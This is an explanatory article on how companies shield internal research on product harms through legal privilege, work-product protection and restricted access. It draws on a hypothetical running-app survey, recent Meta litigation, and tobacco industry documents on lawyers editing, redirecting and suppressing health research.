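# How companies shield internal risk research through lawyers and restricted access

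## What legal privilege protects, and how research comes under it

Companies study the harms of their own products to fix faults, satisfy regulators, or find out why customers leave. The results can also become evidence against them. In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Few documents help a plaintiff more than the defendant's own finding that its product hurts people. In response, some companies commission studies through lawyers, let lawyers edit or stop them, or limit which employees may see the results.

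Most of the evidence about this practice comes from the American tobacco industry and from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The tobacco industry's lawyers took part in decisions about health research during the twentieth century. Meta's handling of research on young users came before several courts after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies in 2021.

How much protection a company gains depends on the law of privilege, the right to withhold certain evidence that a court could otherwise demand. Judges made most of this law case by case, and federal and state courts differ on parts of it. Suppose a company sells a running app that sends daily reminders to keep up a streak. A product researcher proposes a survey of 10,000 users. When the survey is run, 600 users (6 percent) report that the reminders led them to run on an injury and make it worse.

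### A survey with no lawyer involved

At first the company treats the survey as product work. The researcher writes a proposal, her manager approves it, and she presents the results to the team that designs the reminders. Two years later, an injured runner sues the company.

The runner's lawyers can demand nearly everything: the proposal, the questionnaire, the raw answers, the drafts, the slides and the chat messages in which the team argued over what to do. They can question the researcher under oath. They may also learn who opened the file. A federal magistrate judge ordered Meta to produce "collaborator" and "viewer" data for dozens of trial exhibits, according to Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits*. Commercial secrecy is a weak defence. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Privileged and Confidential Documents*, a guide to an archive of tobacco company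 papers, explains that companies often have to give trade secrets to the other side, under a court order that forbids the recipient to pass them on.

### The researcher writes to a lawyer

Now suppose the researcher sends the report to the company's in-house lawyer before presenting her results, and asks whether the company must warn its users. Attorney-client privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, and it covers her question and the lawyer's answer. Under the D.C. Superior Court's October 2025 ruling in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the privilege applies only if the client sought legal advice from a lawyer acting as a lawyer, the communication relates to that purpose, the client made it in confidence, and nobody has since given up the protection. The party that claims the privilege must prove that it applies.

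A corporation can talk to its lawyers only through employees, so courts have to decide which employees' communications are privileged. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, learned in 1976 that a foreign subsidiary had paid government officials to win business. Its general counsel sent a questionnaire to managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and some 33 other officers and employees. The Internal Revenue Service demanded the answers and the interview notes. A court of appeals held that the privilege covered only the "control group", the senior people who could act on the lawyers' advice.

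The Supreme Court rejected that limit. It reasoned that middle-level and junior employees can also cause legal trouble for a company, and that they often have the information its lawyer needs. The justices declined to write a general rule, but they relied on several facts. Upjohn's employees answered at the direction of their superiors, on matters within their duties, and knew that the company wanted legal advice. The company also kept their answers confidential.

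The court of appeals had feared that a broad privilege would create a "zone of silence" over corporate affairs. The Supreme Court answered that the privilege covers communications, not facts. An employee need not reveal what she told the lawyer, but she cannot withhold a relevant fact merely because she also told the lawyer about it. In the Court's view, the privilege left the tax authorities no worse off than if Upjohn's employees had never written to counsel, because the authorities could still question the employees themselves. They had already interviewed about 25 of them.

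The runner's lawyers therefore cannot obtain the researcher's question about warnings, but they can obtain the report she attached to it, which she wrote for the product team. They can also ask her under oath how many users reported injuries. A federal magistrate judge made a similar distinction in the Meta litigation in June 2026. The Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that the judge ordered the company to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck but denied the states access to the communications with lawyers.

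The rule that facts are not privileged does not give anyone access to the document in which a lawyer wrote them down, though litigants sometimes read it that way. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who relied on the Supreme Court's statement of the rule when she sought the notes of a county lawyer who had investigated her complaint. The law firm considers this a misreading.

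The reasoning in *Upjohn* also applies less well to research than to an investigation of past conduct. Upjohn's managers already knew about the payments, so the government could question them. Before the running-app survey, nobody knew that 6 percent of users would report an aggravated injury. If a lawyer had commissioned the survey and shared the result only with an outside consultant, the plaintiff would have few people to question. She might have to run her own survey years later, without the company's access to its users. It is harder to claim in that case that the privilege leaves an opponent no worse off, unless one assumes that the company would not have done the research without the protection.

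### Research with two purposes

Most corporate research has some business use, and lawyers often advise on business as well as law. Federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, apply the primary-purpose test, under which the privilege protects a communication with mixed aims only if its main purpose was legal advice. The appeals court adopted this test in *In re Grand Jury* (2022), a dispute over tax papers that a company and a law firm had withheld from a grand jury. They had asked for a broader test that would protect a document if it was created because of anticipated litigation. The judges refused, partly because such a test would encourage companies to add "layers of lawyers to every business decision".

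Under this test, the original survey stays open to discovery even if the researcher copies a lawyer on every message, because the company ran it to decide what to do about the reminders. The law firm Proskauer likewise concludes from the Sixth Circuit's decision in *In re FirstEnergy Corp.* that copying counsel on a document or labelling it privileged does not make it privileged. If the general counsel requests a memo on whether the findings oblige the company to warn users, that memo would pass the test.

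Privilege is difficult to determine when a document serves legal and non-legal purposes about equally. In *Kellogg*, the federal appeals court in Washington asked only whether legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of a communication, which is easier for a company to show than that it was the main purpose. The Ninth Circuit saw merit in that test but left open whether to adopt it, and thought it would change the result only in truly close cases.

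Companies can also claim privilege for messages between employees. The tobacco companies did so for messages that contained legal advice or asked for information needed to give it, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's classification of their claims. If the researcher tells a colleague what counsel thought of her slides, the company can claim privilege for that part of the message even though no lawyer wrote or received it.

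### A study made for a lawsuit

Before the injured runner sues, her lawyer sends the company a letter threatening a lawsuit. The general counsel wants to judge how strong the claim is, so she hires a consultant to repeat the survey. The new survey is counsel-directed research, which means a study that lawyers commission, supervise or receive so that the company can claim legal protection for it.

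The company can also invoke work-product protection, which covers material that a party or its representative, such as a lawyer or consultant, prepares because they expect litigation. To decide whether a document qualifies, courts in the Ninth Circuit ask whether it would have existed in substantially similar form without the prospect of a lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply this broader causal test to attorney-client privilege because the two doctrines have different aims. The privilege exists so that clients will speak frankly to lawyers about any legal matter, while work-product protection keeps one side from taking advantage of the other's preparation.

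Work-product protection is easier to overcome in one respect, because a court can order disclosure if the opponent shows a substantial need for the material and cannot obtain its equivalent without undue hardship. If the company has since redesigned the reminders, so that nobody can repeat the survey under the old conditions, the runner has a plausible argument for getting the tables. Her argument for getting the general counsel's memo on what the tables mean for the defence is much weaker, because courts give special protection to a lawyer's opinions and legal theories. In *Upjohn*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that disclosure of lawyers' notes of witness interviews required "a far stronger showing" than the ordinary one.

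Showing a protected document to an outsider can end the protection, but companies facing the same legal threat can share material under a joint-defence or common-interest claim. If a rival app maker has received a similar letter, the two legal teams can exchange the second survey and their views of it, and each can refuse to hand over what it received. The document must already qualify as legal advice or preparation for litigation, so sharing ordinary business research this way does not protect it.

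### What happens once the runner sues

The threatening letter also creates a duty to preserve evidence, because a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep whatever is relevant to it. Its lawyers normally issue a litigation hold, an instruction to employees to preserve documents because a lawsuit has begun or is likely. If the researcher deletes the raw answers after the letter arrives, that could be spoliation, the destruction or irreversible alteration of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. Privilege would not excuse the deletion.

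In discovery the company may withhold documents it believes are protected, but it has to say what it is withholding. It usually does this in a privilege log, which lists each withheld document and the reason for withholding it. Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) notes that the federal rules do not strictly require a log, but that since December 2025 they have required the parties to discuss at the outset how they will describe withheld material. An entry might read "researcher to in-house counsel, request for legal advice about user survey". The runner's lawyers would not see the message, but they would know that a survey existed and could ask for the survey itself.

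Privilege logs in large cases are hard to check. In October 2026 Meta agreed that an independent special master, a person appointed to help the court, would review its withheld documents again (Atkins, 2026, *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master*). The judge had refused to let the company use an AI tool to recheck the 170,000 documents at issue.

Companies also hand over privileged documents by mistake. A demand to return a document because it is privileged is called a clawback. Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence supports these demands, but EDRM's *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26* (2026) warns that the protection is limited and that parties must follow their own agreements to benefit from it.

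A company can also waive the privilege, or give it up, by revealing the substance of the legal advice. If it discloses a favourable part to gain an advantage in the lawsuit, the court may order it to disclose the rest of the advice on the same subject. The D.C. Superior Court has read the law to mean that a general public statement does not waive the privilege. Under that reading, the chief executive of the company in our example could say on television that it never buries research, and counsel's advice about the survey would remain privileged.

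When the parties disagree about whether the company may withhold a document, the judge may read it privately (an in camera review) to decide. An opponent who wants a review to look for proof of a crime or fraud must first offer some evidence. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court required enough evidence to support a reasonable belief that the review may turn up such proof. If the opponent meets that standard, the trial judge decides whether to conduct the review.

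A client can lose the privilege under the crime-fraud exception, which usually has two elements. As the D.C. Superior Court states them, the client consulted the lawyer for help in committing a crime or fraud, and misused the lawyer's advice or services. Some courts, including that one, extend the exception to other serious misconduct that undermines the adversary system. Courts also disagree about the standard of proof. The D.C. court requires probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the exception applies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) notes that other courts require proof that the exception more likely than not applies.

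For example, *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes a federal court in California as saying that courts have refused to shield advice to destroy evidence. If counsel told the researcher to delete the raw answers after the lawsuit began, the runner could seek both the message containing that instruction and a remedy for the lost data.

### Six practices, and which of them are lawful

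Companies that want to limit what their research can do to them in court have several methods, which they can combine:

- Commissioning research through counsel: a lawyer orders the study and receives the results, often from an outside consultant, in place of the product team.
- Copying counsel on ordinary research: employees add a lawyer to messages about a study that they would have run anyway, or mark its report as privileged.
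- Editing the wording: a lawyer changes or removes phrases, figures or conclusions, or advises the researcher to do so.
- Redirecting or stopping a study: on legal advice, the company changes the question, drops the part most likely to produce a damaging answer, or ends the work.
- Restricting access: the company limits which employees may see research, raw data or internal discussion of it.
- Moving or destroying records: the company transfers files to a law firm, an affiliate or another country, or deletes them.

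The first five are ordinarily lawful, but that does not mean they create a privilege. No general rule requires a company to finish every study it begins or to show the results to all its staff, although some regulated products carry testing and reporting duties. Handling research lawfully does not excuse a company for lying to customers or regulators about what it found. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice describe editing drafts as routine legal work, such as pointing out that a report presents one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion. They quote a Los Angeles court which held that advice on how to direct, characterise and publish research stays privileged as long as the company does not destroy evidence about the research or conceal it in litigation.

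Whether a company may lawfully move or delete records depends mostly on when and why it does so. It may move files if it can still find them and produces them when the law requires, and it may delete old ones under a routine policy while it has no duty to keep them. Once it expects a lawsuit, it cannot lawfully destroy relevant records or hide them from discovery.

Courts have split over whether privilege protects lawyers' advice to edit and redirect research while a lawsuit is pending. The D.C. Superior Court found probable cause to apply the crime-fraud exception to such advice at Meta, and the District's highest court declined to overturn its orders (Law360, *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*). Two California courts refused to apply the exception to the same documents.

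## What tobacco company documents show about lawyers and health research

Lawyers for American cigarette makers used or proposed all six of these practices, and they often wrote down their reasons. The fullest early record comes from Brown & Williamson, a subsidiary of British American Tobacco (BAT) that was then the third-largest cigarette company in the United States. In May 1994, a box of 4,000 pages of internal company papers arrived at the office of Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. The University of California Press, in its description of *The Cigarette Papers*, identifies the sender only as "Mr. Butts". Brown & Williamson said that a former paralegal at one of its law firms had stolen the documents.

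The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published a series of papers on the documents in July 1995, including two about lawyers. *Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits* (Hanauer, Bero and colleagues, 1995) examines how attorneys handled the company's own research. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) covers the choice of outside scientists to fund and the industry's use of their results. Both studies drew on the anonymously delivered documents, documents from Congress and the private papers of a former BAT officer. The researchers used all the material they had, including confidential research reports and memos between lawyers, rather than a sample.

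The collection was not a random sample of company files. The paralegal, Merrell Williams, had been cataloguing documents by how much damage each could do in a lawsuit when he began to smuggle them out, according to *Act III, Scene 2*, a web page by the American television documentary series Frontline. Later additions brought the total to about 10,000 pages and included papers that Brown & Williamson released to counter press stories, according to Times Higher Education's *Stubbing out the truth*. A single lawsuit in Minnesota later forced the industry to produce about 35 million pages, according to *Decades of Deceit*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999).

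The leaked papers can prove that a lawyer gave certain advice, and sometimes why, but not how common the advice was. They often don't show whether anyone followed it. Today's much larger archive, the UCSF Industry Documents Library, also has gaps. It includes records of documents that six companies withheld as privileged.

### Controlling what scientists wrote

Hanauer and colleagues found that lawyers tried to control the language scientists used to discuss smoking and health. The lawyers did this because product lawsuits depend heavily on what the manufacturer knew, and the earliest smokers' cases depended partly on whether the companies could have foreseen the danger.

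In a 1970 letter to Brown & Williamson's general counsel, David Hardy of the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote that evidence that the company actually knew smoking to be dangerous would largely prove a smoker's claim for compensation and could also support punitive damages. Ciresi and colleagues quote the letter at length. Hardy was less worried about what "known enemies" of the industry said than about employees of the company or its parent who might "become the spokesmen against us". His example was the minutes of a 1969 BAT research conference, which mentioned the possibility that smoke caused lung cancer, emphysema and bronchitis. He doubted that an average juror would accept the "subtle distinctions and explanations" the defence would have to offer. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Sought to Cull Studies as 'Deadwood'* (1994) printed these passages and much else from the leaked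 papers.

The American lawyers worried most about BAT's scientists in Europe, because the scientists wrote bluntly. At a 1962 conference in England, BAT's research director suggested that the company treat the causal link between smoking and lung cancer as proven. A board member replied that a man in such a responsible position could not stand up and say so, "whatever you might think privately".

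J. Kendrick Wells, corporate counsel at Brown & Williamson, is the lawyer named most often in the leaked memos. In June 1984 he wrote that "direct lawyer involvement" was necessary in everything BAT did on smoking and health, from the time a project was conceived. He also made handwritten revisions to a company paper on the smoking and health debate. Frontline's *Act III, Scene 1* calls the edited version a public relations exercise and says that by then Wells was deciding which data the company's own scientists could see.

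Some legal editing only removes careless overstatement, but a lawyer at Liggett & Myers, another cigarette maker, objected to a letter because doctors would understand it correctly. In 1963 the company wanted to write to doctors about the filter in its Lark cigarette, which removed gases that impair the cilia, the tiny hairs that help to clear the lungs. The lawyer, Fred Haas, warned in a memo that the letter could "knock the props from under us" in future litigation. Liggett had always told courts that results in animals do not carry over directly to people. Haas expected doctors who read the letter to conclude, "and rightly so", that the company now thought its animal studies relevant to human health. The memo appears in *Secret Attorney-Client Documents Are Evidence of Potential Crimes or Fraud* (1997), a report by the minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight,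 who had obtained a small set of Liggett's legal papers.

### Routing reports to lawyers, and asking for fewer of them

In two 1979 memos, Wells proposed that Brown & Williamson's law department be the first to receive the reports that BAT's laboratories sent to the company's headquarters in Louisville, Kentucky. Brown & Williamson could then claim that BAT had produced the reports for litigation and withhold them as work product. Hanauer and colleagues describe this as an effort to bring all potentially damaging internal science under work-product protection and attorney-client privilege.

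The legal basis for such a claim looks weak. BAT had been running biological research since the 1960s as part of its business, and sending the reports to lawyers does not change why a laboratory did the experiments. The memos also weaken the claim they propose, because they give withholding the reports as the reason for sending them to lawyers.

A doubtful claim of privilege can still keep documents from plaintiffs who lack the money to contest it. Court records showed 50 liability claims against Brown & Williamson in the 1980s, and the Los Angeles Times reached the lawyers in 49 of them. The company had not handed over significant material in any of the 49 before the plaintiff gave up or the judge dismissed the claim. It is hard to say how much of this success came from privilege, because the companies also resisted every motion and appealed every ruling they could. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds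 boasted in a memo that the industry won by making its opponents spend all their money. When one smoker asked about research on the health consequences of smoking, Brown & Williamson objected that the phrase "the health consequences of cigarette smoking" was unintelligible. Plaintiffs who ran out of money fighting such objections never got to test whether a laboratory report was work product.

By the mid-1980s Wells was trying to keep sensitive information from reaching the company at all. In a memo of February 1986 he wrote that he had asked the company's scientists and engineers to stop requesting status reports on all but the most vital BAT research. Instead, they would receive about half a page twice a year on each project they wanted to follow. He worried that even these short reports might contain something harmful and could "serve as road maps for a plaintiff's lawyer". On 17 February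 1986 he noted that project 430 would apparently measure how much smoke stays in the respiratory tract, and that a plaintiff could use such data. Frontline interprets the "excluded projects" listed at the end of that memo as things the company would claim not to know about.

This is an unusually strict form of restricted access, since the American company was limiting what it would learn from work it helped pay for. It has an advantage over privilege, because a report that never reaches Louisville needs no entry in a privilege log, and no judge there can order the company to produce a copy it doesn't have. But it also left the company's engineers to design cigarettes with less information about what smoke does in the body.

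### The "deadwood" memorandum

In a memo dated 17 January 1985 and headed "Document Retention", Wells wrote that he had advised Earl Kohnhorst, the vice president in charge of research, to clear out the scientific files. Wells had marked with an X the reports he considered "deadwood in the behavioral and biological studies area". He suggested that Kohnhorst have those reports boxed and put in the basement, and the company would then consider shipping them to BAT in England. Kohnhorst was to tell his staff that this was an effort to remove deadwood, and that no one "should make any notes, memos or lists".

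The memo listed the Janus studies among the "deadwood". Janus was the code name for a secret biological research programme that contractors or staff in Germany carried out for BAT between 1965 and 1978. Some of its experiments confirmed that mice developed tumours when painted with tar from tobacco smoke. A plaintiff trying to prove what the industry knew, and when, would have wanted those reports.

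Several details make it hard to accept that the company was just routinely clearing out old paper. It was facing lawsuits over smoking, and a lawyer had picked out the reports, although the head of research could presumably better judge which science was obsolete. Stephen Bundy, a professor of legal ethics, told the Los Angeles Times that the company would have had no reason to keep the documents if they were deadwood. Richard Lempert, a professor of law and sociology, found it suspicious that the company meant to store them but wanted no list showing they were there. New Jersey, one of the states where smokers had sued, made it a crime to conceal or remove a document to keep it out of a pending case.

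Nobody has established whether Brown & Williamson followed the memo's advice. The company refused to say, and Frontline treats the memo as an order that the company may never have carried out.

In 1969 R.J. Reynolds's research director, Murray Senkus, wrote to the legal department that he foresaw no difficulty in removing certain reports from the research files. Once it became clear that a successful defence required it, he wrote, "we will promptly remove all such reports from our files". Reynolds already invalidated about 15 reports a year for errors or pointless speculation, and Senkus wrote that, as a milder option, it could invalidate these by citing misinterpretation of data, or have their authors rewrite "those sections which appear objectionable". An Associated Press report from April 1998, when jurors in Minnesota saw the memo, noted that no testimony or document that day suggested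 anyone had removed the reports.

The only direct account of destruction is a recollection by Frank Colby, a retired Reynolds research director. He told David Kessler, a former head of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, that the company's general counsel had once taken him into a vault and ordered him to destroy papers on benzopyrene, a carcinogen. Taylor's *Tobacco Lawyers and the Case For Cover-up Reform* repeats the story from Kessler's book and dates the event to almost fifty years earlier. The lack of documents does not refute Colby, since a successful purge would leave little trace, but it means the archive contains much stronger evidence of plans to remove research than of actual removal.

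### The special projects of the Council for Tobacco Research

Cigarette makers promised the public that independent scientists would study the dangers of smoking. In 1954 they ran an advertisement in 448 newspapers, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which announced a joint research body and said that experts "disinterested in the cigarette industry" would judge research proposals. The body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, had awarded more than $223 million in grants by 1993. In court, the industry's lawyers cited that money as proof that the companies had honestly searched for the truth.

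The council had a second channel for funding research, which it called "special projects". The Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* used the leaked letters to describe how it worked. A lawyer at Shook, Hardy & Bacon or at a New York firm, Jacob, Medinger & Finnegan, would write to the top lawyers of the big cigarette companies and ask them to approve a grant for a particular researcher. The council's scientific advisory board had no say. Scores of scientists and organisations received money this way during the 1970s and 1980s. One of them, Henry Rothschild of Louisiana State University, got a special-project grant to study genetic and environmental factors in lung cancer after the council rejected him for ordinary funding in 1981.

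The documents record some of the lawyers' criteria for choosing research. In 1972 Haas, by then Liggett's general counsel, recommended a Harvard proposal as a special project. He told his colleagues that its lead researcher, Gary Huber, had made clear that no research would rest on the hypothesis that smoking causes any disease. A year earlier Haas had favoured a cancer study at Washington University, outside the council, because he could not see how it might "ricochet to our detriment". Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, told his chairman in a 1978 memo that the special projects were also meant to find scientists and doctors who could serve as witnesses in lawsuits or before legislators.

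Some researchers funded by the tobacco industry publicly supported its position. Rothschild testified for the industry before Congress. Carl Seltzer, formerly of Harvard's public health school and a regular recipient of industry funding, toured Australia in 1979, where the press widely quoted his view that smoking does not cause heart disease. Opponents of a 1980 California ballot measure to control smoking cited several grantees as sceptics about the harm of secondhand smoke without disclosing who had funded them. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, a study in JAMA, concludes that scientific merit played little role in selecting the projects, and that the industry sometimes used the results to covertly influence policymakers.

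Rothschild denied that the money came with conditions and said he did not think anyone had restricted what he could find. Seltzer said the council also supported research contrary to the companies' interests. A lawyer at Shook, Hardy & Bacon said the work was not secret and grantees could publish. All of this may be true. A funder who picks researchers because they already doubt that smoking causes disease does not need to tell them what to conclude. Even if each researcher reports honestly, the published literature will contain more doubt than if the advisory board had spent the same money.

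For the lawyers, the council also offered a protection that privilege could not, because research by an independent body could not so easily count as a company's own knowledge. Pepples wrote in September 1978 that a responsible manufacturer needs to know the state of the science but "cannot afford the risk of having in-house work turn sour". Research that a company did itself, or ordered under contract, could become "the smoking pistol in a lawsuit" if it went wrong. The argument that council research was not company knowledge holds only if the council was independent, and its special projects were not.

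In March 1977 Pepples was "somewhat jarred" to learn that the council's ordinary grants were paying for tests that tried to produce tumours in mice by injecting them with smoke condensate. He called these "red light" tests and feared what would happen if the results came out in a hearing or a lawsuit. Edward Jacob, whose firm handled many of the special projects, had not known about the tests either. The lawyers therefore did not control everything the council funded, and the JAMA finding about scientific merit fits the special projects better than the whole programme. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a study of the industry's later scientific events, notes that the industry's 1998 settlement with the American states required the council to dissolve.

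### Research stopped or moved abroad

The best-known case of a company stopping a study comes from Philip Morris. In the early 1980s two of its scientists, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, studied how nicotine affects the behaviour of rats. The rats would give up food and water to get it. In 1983 a Shook, Hardy & Bacon lawyer advised the company that "performing and publishing" research on nicotine seemed unwise "from a litigation point of view". Soon afterwards Philip Morris ordered the two researchers to suppress a study, closed their laboratory and dismissed them. This account is from Taylor, again following Kessler. The sequence suggests that the legal advice mattered, but a company can have several reasons to close a laboratory, and the advice alone does not show who made the decision or why.

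Philip Morris's legal papers confirm that its lawyers studied the experiments closely. SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only* describes a draft by Shook, Hardy & Bacon that analyses DeNoble and Mele's internal studies for a Philip Morris official. The privilege log listed it as a report from outside counsel "regarding summary of scientific research articles on nicotine". A plaintiff's lawyer reading that entry would have had no reason to suspect that the document covered the company's own rat experiments.

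The Los Angeles Times' *RJR Lawyers Quashed Research, Memo Says* reports that a 104-page internal Reynolds memo from 1985 described how, over some thirty years, company lawyers limited what scientists could study, publish and say about their findings. The suppressed work included a company scientist's method for removing carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke.

Some research never started. Helmut Wakeham, a senior researcher at Philip Morris, was questioned under oath about a "gentleman's agreement" among the manufacturers not to do biological research in-house. He conceded that he had once written that the industry's scientists had "not been permitted to make a contribution" because of the lawsuits. *Pure Smoke* (Givelber 2005), a study of whether liability discouraged safer cigarettes, quotes the exchange from an earlier law article. The agreement cannot have been absolute, because Philip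 Morris later had a laboratory for research on rats.

Liggett let the research continue but stopped the product that came out of it. By the end of 1978 it had spent $13 million, working with an outside contractor, on tests to find what in smoke causes tumours. It found that adding palladium, a metal, and nitrate to the tobacco cut the number of cancerous tumours in mice by up to 100 percent. An undated memo, which the committee's minority staff attribute to Liggett's lawyers, predicted "major health benefits". In October 1977 the general counsel, Joseph Greer, drafted an analysis of the consequences of selling the cigarette. Liggett had argued in recent lawsuits that painting tar on mice was not a valid scientific test. Greer wrote that if the company now advertised that its treated tobacco gave mice 80 percent fewer tumours, it would have "obliterated its defense". It might also have to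 put stronger warnings on its existing brands.

Liggett never sold the cigarette. The minority staff of the Committee on Government Reform and Oversight infer that Greer's advice prevailed. Their inference is supported by a review from Jones, Day, Reavis & Pogue, a law firm that represented Reynolds. The review, which Givelber quotes, concluded that Liggett dropped its plans because it feared litigation and was under pressure from competitors. Of these cases, Liggett's shows most clearly how legal risk could affect smokers as well as litigation, although nobody knows whether the results in mice would have held in people.

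The evidence that companies moved research abroad to escape American courts is weaker. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, a study of Philip Morris scientists and a research institute in Bangkok, lists the company's purchase of INBIFO, a research institute in Cologne, Germany, among its ways of influencing science. But a company might buy a foreign laboratory for its staff, equipment or prices, so the purchase alone doesn't prove that Philip Morris was trying to avoid legal discovery. The Janus research was done for a British parent company, so its location in Germany is less surprising. Wells's memo is stronger evidence because it proposed sending existing American files overseas. Keeping documents abroad could indeed help protect them. When a congressional committee later demanded privileged tobacco papers, its subpoenas left out about 2,000 documents that a foreign company held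 in England.

### How scholars read the pattern, and how the industry answered

For *Tobacco industry lawyers as "disease vectors"*, Guardino and Daynard (2007) searched an online archive of once-secret industry documents, along with court transcripts, rulings and articles. They found lawyers who gauged and tried to influence what company scientists believed, vetted in-house research and told scientists not to publish damaging results. They also found efforts to "manufacture" privilege for sensitive documents. In their view, much of this conduct had little or nothing to do with practising law, and it helped tobacco-related disease spread.

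Their study makes it unlikely that Wells was just one overzealous lawyer. But a search for lawyers who interfered with research will mostly find lawyers who did, and it doesn't show how many studies went ahead without interference. The scholarship is also less varied than the number of publications suggests. Glantz was a longtime critic of the industry when he helped write the JAMA papers, and Guardino and Daynard worked under the same federal grant as Givelber. A European Environment Agency chapter states that lawyers and executives, rather than scientists, controlled the industry's research, but this goes further than the documents support. Pepples's surprise at the mouse tests and the lawyers' constant trouble with BAT's scientists suggest that the lawyers' control had limits.

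What company staff wrote is stronger evidence that the companies knew smoking causes disease and addiction than how their lawyers behaved. In July 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote that the company was selling "nicotine, an addictive drug", and that research would probably find something in smoke that led to cancer. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), the introduction to the JAMA series, relies instead on the lawyers' behaviour, arguing that a company that truly doubted the harms should not have feared that new research would help its opponents. But Hardy's letter gives a reason why even a sincere doubter would worry, which is that jurors might mistake a loosely worded sentence for a confession.

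The industry's lawyers defended their role when more of the papers came out. David Bernick, a defence lawyer in the Minnesota trial, said that people had been suing the industry since 1954 and that any client in that position would consult a lawyer. He complained that the other side was taking documents out of context. He also said there was no evidence that lawyers had cleansed the files, and that the documents shown in court proved the companies had kept them. Scott Appleton, a Brown & Williamson scientist, testified that he saw nothing improper in lawyers advising on how to draft a report, especially if they found it ambiguous. McDermott (2002), a lawyer for Reynolds, writes in *The Assault on the Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Doctrine* that Williams had tried to extort money from Brown & Williamson with the stolen papers. He calculates that Philip Morris had about one minute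 to explain each sampled document from a forty-year period in the Minnesota review of privilege claims.

Much of this is fair. The lawsuits were real, a single quoted sentence can mislead, and some of the editing was probably routine. Bernick's point about preservation is weaker, because there is no way to tell from the surviving documents what else was once in the files. It is also hard to imagine a context in which the instruction to keep no lists, or the plan to call BAT's laboratory reports litigation material, would be innocent. Brown & Williamson had a chance to supply the context in 1994, but its spokesman said the company could not discuss the papers because attorney-client privilege covered them.

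Bernick also thought that nothing in the documents would have made a real difference to people who smoked. He had some support on lung cancer, since American cigarette packets had carried health warnings since 1966. His view looks weaker on addiction, because Yeaman called nicotine addictive in 1963, yet the heads of the tobacco companies were still telling Congress under oath in 1994 that they believed it was not.

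## How courts opened research files that tobacco and asbestos firms called privileged

Smokers began suing cigarette makers in the 1950s, but for more than thirty years almost none of the papers described above reached a plaintiff. The first large disclosure came in the 1980s, when the judge in *Cipollone*, a New Jersey case, made the companies hand over thousands of pages. Even so, Brown & Williamson had produced only 1,350 pages before 1994, and BAT's British companies none. In the Minnesota lawsuit that began that year, Brown & Williamson alone produced more than four million pages. These figures come from Ciresi and colleagues, who represented the state of Minnesota and wrote the fullest account of how courts opened the files.

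Privilege was only part of the reason these files stayed secret. The companies claimed it for about 230,000 documents in Minnesota, while the full production was about 35 million pages. Much of the rest consisted of ordinary company documents that earlier plaintiffs could not afford to pursue.

It is hard to know how many early verdicts the hidden papers would have changed. In a 1960 trial against R.J. Reynolds, the judge believed the jury had never got past the question of whether smoking caused the plaintiff's lung cancer. Reynolds had in its files a 1953 survey in which one of its own scientists, Claude Teague, concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link. Ciresi and colleagues think such documents would surely have changed the verdict. But Teague was reviewing other people's studies, which a plaintiff could have cited without him. His survey would have helped mainly by showing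 that a Reynolds scientist found them persuasive.

### Haines v. Liggett

H. Lee Sarokin, a federal judge in New Jersey, was the first judge to look closely at the tobacco industry's privileged research files. Susan Haines was suing several cigarette companies on behalf of the estate of Peter Rossi, who had smoked for forty years. She wanted the papers on the Council for Tobacco Research's "special projects", which were studies that industry lawyers had chosen. According to the appeal court's opinion in *Haines v. Liggett Group Inc* (Aldisert, 1992), the companies handed over more than 2,000 documents, including their correspondence with the researchers, and withheld about 1,500 others.

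In May 1991 a magistrate judge read some of the papers and sided with the companies, deciding that Haines had not shown enough to invoke the crime-fraud exception. A week later a special master, Joel Pisano, found that the companies had funded the projects on their lawyers' advice, chiefly to develop evidence for lawsuits, and that privilege or work-product protection covered all but eight of the documents.

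In February 1992, Sarokin reversed the magistrate judge in *Haines v. Liggett Group*. He largely accepted that the papers were of a kind the law protects, but he thought the special projects might be part of a fraud. The industry had promised the public independent research and full disclosure of the results. The strongest evidence in the ruling is notes from a 1981 meeting of company lawyers. One of them, named Jacob, explained that if the council's scientific director liked a project, it became a council special project, and if he did not, "it became a lawyer's special project". Jacob also said the lawyers had feared discovery of two researchers' work by the Federal Trade Commission and "did not want it out in the open".

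The notes are good evidence that lawyers chose the funding channel partly to keep work away from a regulator. Sarokin also concluded that the industry diverted research likely to show that smoking was harmful into the lawyers' channel. The notes are weaker evidence for this because they do not record what the studies found. Pisano had also noted that the special-project researchers could publish their results.

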